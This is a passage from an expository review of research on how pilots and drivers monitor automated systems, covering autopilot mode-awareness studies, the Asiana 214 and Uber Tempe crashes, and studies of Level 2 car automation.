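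The list shows that professionals lose track of automated systems, sometimes fatally, but not whether they do so more often as the systems improve. All but two of the events happened between 1972 and 1996, and nobody chose them to be representative.

Three of the events involved the same confusion on the Airbus A320, whose pilots could set a descent as an angle or as a speed. At Gatwick in 1988, a crew programmed a three-degree path while mistakenly in speed mode and almost landed three miles short. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error only after the plane dropped well below its proper path. Near Strasbourg in 1992, a crew apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees and flew into the ground. Other crews may have made the same mistake and corrected it within seconds, leaving no record.

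### Whether pilots notice what the autopilot is doing

An airliner's autopilot has many modes that determine, for example, whether it holds an altitude or follows a programmed descent. It sometimes changes mode without any action by the pilots. The current modes appear in small letters at the top of the main flight display, and on the Boeing 747-400 a green box surrounds each new mode for ten seconds.

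Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested whether pilots notice these changes in a simulator study described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The flight included a late change of runway, new altitude restrictions and other events that disturbed the automation, and a camera tracked where the pilots looked.

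*Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA review by Mumaw, Billman and Feary, reports that pilots failed to look at a new mode within 20 seconds in 34 percent of cases where they had changed it themselves. They also failed to look at 31 percent of automatic changes that they had reason to expect, and 40 percent of those they had less reason to expect.

The experimenters also put the aircraft into a cruise mode in which it would not begin its descent automatically. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the wrong mode but done nothing. Three other times, the display showed, for several minutes, a mode that made no sense for that phase of flight. Pilots looked at these false modes 31 times and called out the error once.

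Looking more often would therefore not have been enough. Mumaw and Billman suggest in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that some pilots may have seen the letters without taking them in, while others may not have understood what the mode would do. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain it. With the false modes, the aircraft was presumably still behaving normally, which would have given the pilots some reason to ignore the display.

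In a study by Björklund and colleagues, six ordinary two-pilot crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, and the autopilot changed mode 521 times. Airline policy required pilots to check each change on the display and call it out. They made only 146 callouts, 114 of them before looking at the display. Pilots failed to look at the display within 20 seconds for 40 percent of the 418 changes with usable eye data.

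These percentages are easy to misread. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that Boeing research showed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes go "undetected". That figure probably comes from the 747 study, which Boeing took part in, so it isn't independent confirmation. The study also measured where pilots looked, and a pilot who has just pressed a button may know which mode he selected without looking. Because most mode changes are harmless, a pilot who doesn't look at 40 percent of them doesn't necessarily miss 40 percent of failures.

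Neither experiment varied how reliable the autopilot was. A more recent one at Delft University of Technology varied the degree of automation instead, comparing flying by hand with flying on autopilot. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, had 20 professional pilots fly a simulated light aircraft while one engine gradually lost power or ice built up. Each pilot faced both problems in both conditions.

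Pilots noticed the failing engine after about 20 seconds, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. Most of those on autopilot noticed it from a drop on an engine gauge, perhaps because they had more time to look at the gauge. The ice did not show up on any gauge. Pilots noticed it after 70 seconds on average by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, much as an autopilot does.

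In this simulator the control column moved whenever the autopilot made a correction. Only two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column didn't notice the ice until the stall, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off it. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more careful ones may have been more likely both to hold the column and to notice the ice early, but the difference is large. Some newer aircraft have controls that don't move with the autopilot, which removes this cue.

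### Wandering thoughts and fading skills

In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler interrupted 18 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, fewer of the pilots' thoughts were about the immediate task (27 percent instead of 50) and more were about planning and other higher-level matters (56 percent instead of 29). This is what designers hope automation will do. But when the flight was going to plan, 21 percent of thoughts had nothing to do with flying, compared with 7 percent when it was going badly.

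The pilots' minds wandered most when little seemed to need their attention. This fits the idea that reliable automation lowers monitoring, but it doesn't establish how many failures they would have missed. In a 2015 study of routine monitoring, Casner and Schooler found that pilots' minds also wandered during checks, which sometimes led to missed callouts, and that other tasks often interrupted the monitoring. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, the pilots did not get steadily worse over time. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the study also suggested that pilots have some control over when their minds wander, and may be able to stop it for a short period that they know is important. That would help during a landing, but not when a failure comes without warning.

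Casner, Schooler and two colleagues also tested Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade, by having 16 airline pilots fly a 747-400 simulator with progressively less automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Hand-flying skills therefore seem to last longer than Bainbridge feared, but the pilots struggled with the skills a supervisor needs to understand what has gone wrong.

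### Asiana flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The weather was good, investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft, and its automation worked as designed.

The captain at the controls was experienced but new to the 777. An instructor sat beside him as the monitoring pilot, and a third pilot watched from behind. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent visually. According to the NTSB's accident report, they let the aircraft get well above the proper path.

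The captain selected a different autopilot mode to descend faster. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally controls engine power to maintain speed, but this put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer did. The display showed the new mode more than a minute before impact, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

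At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before impact, the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 or so it needed. The crew should have abandoned the landing then, but they continued. The speed kept falling, and the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was now too low. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet, roughly 16 seconds before impact, and a low-speed alert sounded about five seconds later. By the time they tried to climb away, below 100 feet, the aircraft was no longer able to.

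The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which Gawron reprints, lists several failures. Mismanaging the descent was mainly a failure of skill. Accidentally switching off automatic speed control was a failure of knowledge, since the captain believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The statement also cites complicated automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Not watching the speed was a failure of monitoring, and it allowed the earlier mistakes to cause a crash. A glance at the speed ten seconds earlier would probably have saved the aircraft. Waiting too long to abandon the landing after the danger was plain was a failure of decision.

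Skill and monitoring are hard to separate completely. The NTSB thought more practice flying the 777 by hand would probably have helped the captain notice that his speed was falling. But Asiana's policy was to make full use of the automation, and it did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights.

Reliability may also have played a part. A pilot whose autothrottle has maintained the speed on nearly every flight has good reason to expect it to do so again. The NTSB listed expectation and reliance on automation among the reasons for the poor monitoring, along with workload and fatigue. We can't tell from a single crash whether the crew would have watched the speed more closely if the autothrottle had often failed.

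### Why flying became safer anyway

If better automation makes people worse supervisors, that has not stopped airline travel from becoming very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Automation spread through the cockpit over the same decades. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

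This is strong evidence against any claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, but little evidence about the miss rate, which can rise even while harm falls. Accident rates also include accidents with other causes, such as engine fires and storms. As those become rarer, automation can account for a growing share of accidents without becoming more dangerous. If automation problems caused one of ten accidents in the past and cause two of five today, their share has risen from 10 to 40 percent and their number has doubled. But if there are now three times as many flights, automation problems cause fewer accidents per flight than before.

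*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* used US accident records to try to isolate the effect of automation. It found that mechanical problems contributed statistically significantly to the total number of accidents between 1983 and 1999 (p = 0.042), while automation problems did not. This is mildly reassuring, but the analysis seems to have had only 16 data points, one per year, and could easily have missed a real effect.

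Time is one of the protections that can limit the damage when pilots monitor poorly. At cruising altitude a crew may have several minutes to deal with a problem, but that helps only if somebody notices it. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew near Miami became absorbed in a landing gear problem, and one of them nudged the controls, which switched off the mode holding their altitude. The plane descended for several minutes and crashed in the Everglades. Crews near the ground have much less time, as in the Asiana accident.

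A second pilot should also help, but the two pilots' lapses are probably related. If they were unrelated and each pilot missed 40 percent of mode changes, both would miss the same change only 16 percent of the time. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the crew switched from manual flight to autopilot, both pilots shifted their attention between the main instruments in the same way instead of dividing the work. A pilot who notices a problem also has to speak up. The NTSB reviewed 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part, and found failures to monitor or challenge in 31. These were often failures to catch another pilot's mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how well people monitor machines. It also leaves out flights on which the second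 pilot caught the mistake.

Airline pilots regularly practice handling failures in a simulator as part of their recurrent training, while most supervisors of automation lack such regular practice. This probably explains part of why pilots' manual skills last. But pilots in a simulator know that something will go wrong, so the training prepares them better to respond to a failure than to notice one after months of uneventful flights.

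Warnings and air traffic controllers can alert pilots to errors that both have missed. In 1989, a Boeing 767 crew approaching Boston switched modes to get back on course and unintentionally left their guidance commanding a descent of 1,800 feet per minute. A ground proximity warning and a call from the tower prompted them to climb away from about 500 feet. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, another crew responded to the same kind of warning but forgot to retract the speed brakes and hit a mountain.

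In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw reviewed 46 accidents from 1998 to 2014. In the vast majority, either no alert warned of the hazard or the alert did not help the crew enough. These accidents show where alerts need improvement, but they don't show that alerts seldom work, because the review excludes flights where an alert prevented an accident.

Warnings and air traffic control seem the strongest of these explanations, since they don't depend on the crew having paid attention beforehand. Extra time and a second pilot help less when everyone aboard has the same mistaken idea of what the automation is doing. More reliable engines, better weather forecasts and better navigation must also have prevented many accidents that had nothing to do with supervision. Researchers can't divide the credit precisely, because no accident database records how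 often the automation failed in each decade and how often crews caught the failures.

### Whether "complacency" explains an accident

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects to attributing accidents to complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel argued that the word labels a crew's behaviour without explaining it. An investigator who knows how the flight ended can always point to something the crew should have checked and call them complacent for not checking it. The claim is then almost impossible to disprove, and the blame falls on the operator.

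Gawron mentions a writer who used the Strasbourg crash as an example of pilots becoming too confident in their automation. The accident list gives its probable cause as a mix-up between an angle and a descent rate, on a panel that had already misled other crews. Calling the pilots complacent would not have helped Airbus identify what to fix. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show this more clearly. As Hollnagel and Dekker point out, the manufacturer had not told pilots that the software responsible for the dives existed, so even diligent pilots would not have known to monitor it.

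Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that complacency and related ideas are supported by a large body of experiments and make falsifiable predictions. In the laboratory, researchers can record how often people check the machine instead of inferring complacency from a bad outcome. They can also predict who will miss more failures, as Parasuraman did when he compared automation of constant and variable reliability.

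The reply is a convincing defense of the term "complacency" in experiments, but not in accident reports. NASA's definition refers to an "unjustified" assumption that all is well. Whether an assumption was justified depends on what the crew knew and how often failures had happened before, not on whether the flight crashed. Investigators would also have to show that the crew checked less than other crews do. Björklund's pilots failed to look at 40 percent of mode changes on simulated flights that were otherwise routine. Overlooking a mode change may therefore help explain a crash, but it may not distinguish that crew from crews who land safely.

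## Studies of drivers on test tracks and over weeks of ordinary driving

Drivers of Level 2 cars lack most of the protections that airline pilots have. They don't practise failures in a simulator, they have no copilot to catch their mistakes, and they may have only a few seconds between noticing a hazard and hitting it. Researchers stage failures on test tracks and in simulators and count how many drivers catch them. They also film drivers on ordinary roads for weeks, mostly while nothing is going wrong.

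### An obstacle after half an hour

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation. Each employee spent about 30 minutes in a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 drove almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the XC90 would reach it.

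The experimenters told the first 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole route but that they should supervise it. Within half an hour, 11 of them had looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for this group, and only one person steered before it did.

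For the other 76 drivers, the car did nothing about the obstacle, so they had to avoid it themselves. The experimenters prepared them better. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 took a half-hour course, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. A warning appeared on the dashboard whenever a driver looked away for too long, and half of the 60 also got a warning if they took their hands off the wheel.

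| Preparation | Warnings | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Course | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Course | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Course | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Course | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent, and the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance.

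The warnings made drivers watch the road more, but this did not prevent the crashes. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who got the warnings looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the first group.

For the 16 drivers with the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did not steer it back. A quarter of an hour later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag, so the first failure doesn't seem to have made all of them alert. It may even have led some of them to think they didn't need to step in, because the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds if the driver did nothing.

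### Seeing the obstacle without acting

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the videos of the 76 drivers and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. This differs from the usual pattern of complacency, in which people miss a failure because they are looking at something else.

Many of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but held back because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." According to a further analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, 95 percent of these drivers had expected the automation to intervene, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. To avoid a crash, a driver has to see the road and also predict correctly what the car will do. The car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, which gave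 these drivers reason to expect that it would act. The 747 pilots who looked at the wrong autopilot mode and did nothing may have made a similar mistake.

Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Both groups first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching it, since most had glimpsed it over a crest. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 low-trust drivers did. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may report high trust to explain why.

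Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel had no detectable effect on crashes. Among the 60 who took the course, 9 of 30 crashed with the requirement and 7 of 30 without it. The groups were so small that the requirement could still have lowered the crash rate by as much as 16 percentage points or raised it by as much as 29. Pipkorn and colleagues think hands on the wheel might help more when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, because the driver may resist by reflex.

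However, how much drivers watch the road is partly related to what they expect the car to do. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the half hour before the obstacle. Someone who expects the car to cope has less reason to look, so the same belief could explain both inattention early in the drive and inaction at the end. A warning that brings the driver's eyes back to the road does not change that belief.

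The main weakness of the Volvo experiments is that nobody drove the same route by hand. Since most drivers avoided the obstacle easily, few people would probably have hit it while steering themselves, but the experiments can't establish how much of the 28 percent is due to automation. The drivers also knew they were on a test track with a safety driver aboard. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and they might have decided differently on a public road.

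An older simulator experiment suggests that people may fail to act even when they feel at risk. De Waard and colleagues (1999) had 20 people ride in an automated highway system, in which cars follow each other closely under computer control. When the system failed and the car closed in on the one ahead, only half of them took over speed control, although they rated this situation as the riskiest. They gave the ratings after the rides, so they may not have felt the danger in time to act.

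### When drivers know that the car won't act

In a newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a city both manually and with automation that let them take their hands off the wheel. About once a minute, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car prepared to turn across the driver's path. In half of these events, the pedestrian or car then moved into that path.

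When a hazard developed, people noticed it about equally early whether they were driving by hand or using automation. But with automation they braked or steered roughly 0.6 to 1 second later, depending on the hazard. At the simulator's 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 metres in a second. People driving by hand were also more likely to respond to pedestrians who turned out not to cross.

The experimenters had told everyone that the automation could not respond to any hazard, so drivers had no good reason to wait for it. Mistaken trust therefore probably doesn't fully explain the slow responses. A person already controlling the speed can ease off slightly as a pedestrian approaches, whereas someone supervising has to decide to take over. Lee and colleagues also asked people to keep the automation on as much as possible, which would have encouraged them to wait. In both explanations,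 the delay comes from the job the driver has been given, so it could appear with a very unreliable car as well as a nearly perfect one.

### Forty minutes of watching

The Volvo drivers faced their obstacle after half an hour, so the vigilance decrement may have added to the effect of their mistaken expectations. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) tested for this decrement by having people spend 40 minutes watching for hazards in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they detected. They also found the work demanding and stressful.

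The same researchers then tested whether boredom or overload was responsible. Sixty students watched stopped cars flash by at foggy junctions and had to press a button when one stuck out into the lane, as about one in 20 did. A car appeared every two seconds for some students and every four seconds for others, and each was visible for only a third of a second. Detection fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. It was worse when the cars came more often and when students could not predict which side of the road the next one would be on. That points to overload, since boredom should have been worse when there was less to do.

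The explanation matters because a bored driver might benefit from having more to do, but an overloaded driver needs less. The experiment may not settle the question for real motorways, though, because its task was more like Mackworth's test with the jumping pointer than ordinary driving. Few drivers supervising automation have to inspect a new car every two seconds, and most hazards on a clear road stay in view for much longer than a third of a second.

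Manual driving also requires sustained attention, so a decline over 40 minutes isn't by itself evidence against automation. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compared the two. According to Lee and colleagues, overall hazard detection did not differ significantly, but it fell more steeply with automation. People also became worse at telling hazards from harmless events and raised more false alarms. Switching the automation on might therefore do little harm to hazard detection on a short trip but more on a long one.

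Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, found a similar difference on real roads. Their participants did a simple detection task while driving a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both by hand and with Level 2 automation. Performance declined more over time with the automation on, and responses were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to the design of the displays and controls, which is plausible, but the cars differed in many other ways.

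None of these studies deliberately varied how reliable the automation was.

### More and less capable cars

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) came closer to doing that in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for the US road safety regulator. They modified an Infiniti so that they could make its automated steering better or worse. They told some of their 96 participants that the steering handled most curves and would rarely need help, and told others that it might struggle with curves. This description was wrong for half the participants. Everyone drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then moved to a test track, where the experimenters gave them texts to answer and videos to watch.

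On the seventh run along the track, participants faced one of two hazards without warning. For some, a safety driver with a hidden steering wheel in the back seat steered the car partly out of its lane. For the others, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a third car that had slowed sharply. Neither the quality of the steering nor what participants had heard about it significantly affected how quickly the event ended.

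The description did change how people behaved on the way there. On public roads, people who had heard the better description had about three times the odds of keeping both hands off the wheel most of the time, however well their car actually steered. That estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1 to 9. On the track, a good description raised the share of time spent looking away from the road by about six percentage points, but only for people whose car really did steer well. Drivers may need both a good description and some experience that supports it before they look away more.

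Because each person had only one surprise, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in response times. Less than an hour on public roads is also little time to learn how good a car's steering is. The study varied the degree of automation along with reliability, because steering that centres the car continuously does more of the driving than steering that only nudges it back at the edge of the lane.

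Several people did not brake for the slow car because they wanted to "see what the car would do." Waiting did no harm because the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, slowed down for them. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who waited in the same way hit the obstacle. The two situations look much alike to a driver, and each time waiting does no harm, the driver is a little more tempted to wait again.

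After the surprise, Russell and colleagues' participants kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away less, by about three percentage points on average. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall significantly, but experiencing a failure seems to change how people behave, at least for the next few laps.

Two more recent simulator studies at the Technical University of Munich followed people for longer. Forty-five people drove home through a city five times, a day or two apart, in a hands-free car that tracked their gaze. In one study, the automation handled everything except some staged failures. In the other, it also reached its limits from time to time and gave four seconds' notice before switching off. Experiencing these limits kept people's trust closer to what the car could do, helped them keep monitoring, and improved their interventions. Still, enough people responded dangerously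 to the failures that the researchers doubted whether current gaze monitoring could keep such cars safe in cities.

This is some of the best evidence from driving that people supervise a less capable car more carefully. But drivers could easily see that car's weaknesses because it signaled each one. A car that fails equally often without a signal might not have the same effect. The comparison is also between two separate studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Finally, better supervision doesn't show that the less capable car would cause less harm, because its driver has to take over more often and could make a mistake each time.

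Hands-free cars on sale today seem to be more reliable than those that require hands on the wheel. *Active Driving Assistance System ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, tested Level 2 systems in heavy traffic. Notable events, such as poor lane centring, happened every 7.2 miles with hands-free systems and every 2.3 miles with hands-on ones. The study didn't measure how well people supervised the cars. Even if drivers of hands-free cars missed every event, they would miss more per mile than drivers of hands-on cars only if the latter missed fewer than about 32 percent. Drivers of hands-on cars probably do miss fewer than that, so the lower event rate doesn't rule out an increase in harm.

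### A month with the same car

Drivers on a test track have used the car for only an hour or so, while owners have months to form habits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people camera-equipped cars for about a month. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) analysed the video from 29 people who drove a 2017 Volvo S90. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

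The researchers looked for moments when a driver had both hands off the wheel or was doing a distracting task that used the eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone. They compared manual driving with driving on Pilot Assist, and the first two weeks with the last two. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, and the researchers changed whom they recruited, so they analysed three groups separately.

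| Group | Drivers | Pilot Assist software | Recruitment | Distraction when using Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Volunteers | Rose in the second half of the month |
| B | 10 | Improved lane centring | Volunteers | Rose in the second half of the month |
| C | 9 | Improved lane centring and new attention reminders | Frequent highway drivers only | High all month, over 30 percent of the time |

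In all three groups, drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported on an earlier IIHS and AgeLab study of ten S90 drivers, but its original figures contained coding errors. After recoding all the Volvo video, the researchers found that the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The 17-fold increase may be so large partly because they seldom let go of the wheel at first.

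The drivers in group C had better software, but they also spent much more time on highways, where Pilot Assist works best. They may have trusted it sooner for that reason, so their results do not establish that better software made people more careless. Comparing groups A and B is fairer because only the lane centring is known to have changed between them. Both groups followed the same pattern, but with ten people in each, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the better steering. Reagan said the team could not be sure that the software explained any of the differences.

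A second study, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 14 first-time users of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. It describes how they dealt with the attention reminders from Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added louder and more insistent alerts, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

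In about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, these drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, they had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. They usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per mile rose 26 percent and escalations per mile fell 64 percent. Video showed that around the alerts, drivers more often looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner once an alert stopped. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, so an engineer who looked only at the escalations could wrongly conclude that they were becoming more attentive.

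This is to be expected given the feedback the drivers were getting. Reminders came every few miles and the same response always cleared them, so the drivers had plenty of practice with reminders but far less with dangerous failures. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver described forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. This driver had apparently come to treat paying attention as a small chore the car required.

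### Whether automation or an easy road is to blame

Drivers tend to switch automation on when the road is easy, and on an easy road they might pick up their phones anyway. Comparing their driving with and without automation can therefore make the automation look worse than it is.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, had participants commute for six to eight weeks in one of five Level 2 models and told them not to use the automation on one day each week. According to the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, the participants were 30 people aged 18 to 55 with no previous experience of automation, and the researchers trained them on the car. Participants used the automation for more than 70 percent of their interstate driving and preferred to drive by hand when conditions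 were demanding.

Cooper and colleagues found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting compared with the control day, and the only distraction that increased was listening to the radio. This conflicts with the IIHS results. The choice of easy roads, the training or the different cars could explain part of the gap. But the choice of roads doesn't easily explain why distraction rose during the month in Volvo groups A and B, because the researchers compared the same people using the same system earlier and later. Cooper and colleagues' drivers also set off more of the cars' warnings as the weeks passed. People probably relax as they get used to partial automation, but it's still uncertain how much more distracted automation makes them than an easy road would.

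It is also uncertain how many failures a distracted driver misses. The month-long studies did not measure this, and dangerous failures were probably too rare to count. If serious failures were as rare as disengagements in Google's 2017 test cars, the Tesla drivers would have encountered about two in 12,000 miles.

The 28 percent figure from the Volvo experiments can't fill this gap, because it applies to people on their first day with a car that had worked almost perfectly until then. After a few months, an owner has seen the car make many small mistakes and may know its limits much better than those drivers did. But the owner has also seen it handle thousands of ordinary situations, perhaps including a few where they waited to see what the car would do and it turned out fine.

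## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

Unlike car owners, test drivers are paid to supervise automation. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

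The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and on video of Vasquez.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system used cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) to detect obstacles.

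| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
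| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second wait | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | Began to steer left |
| 0 | Hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a stationary object or as something travelling along the next lane, not as someone walking across the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

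The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes and moving for about 31 of them. Vasquez spent 34 percent of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the lap before the crash and along the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds.

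Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, so even by their account she was not watching the road.

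About 19 minutes before the crash, the driving system sounded an alert that it was switching itself off, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a failure when warned, but in the crash the warning came a fifth of a second before impact.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. With Volvo's braking off, Vasquez was the only backup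 if Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

Uber had also limited how its own system braked. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the system first waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It gave no alert when the wait began. If braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system only slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The operator therefore had to recognise the emergency unaided and brake within that second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet.

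Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second operator, who noted the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for these notes and removed the second operator, which let it run more cars. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that some employees had raised safety concerns about the change. An Uber spokesperson told the news site CityLab (2018) that the second operator had never been responsible for safety. Ryan Kelley, a former operator, said that in practice the second operator watched the sidewalks for anyone about to step out and made it easier for the driver to stay alert.

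The driver now had to watch the road alone, on eight-to-ten-hour shifts around the same loops, and look away from it to make notes. She also had nobody beside her to object if she picked up a phone.

A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and fired nine. With so few checks, they could have missed many others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

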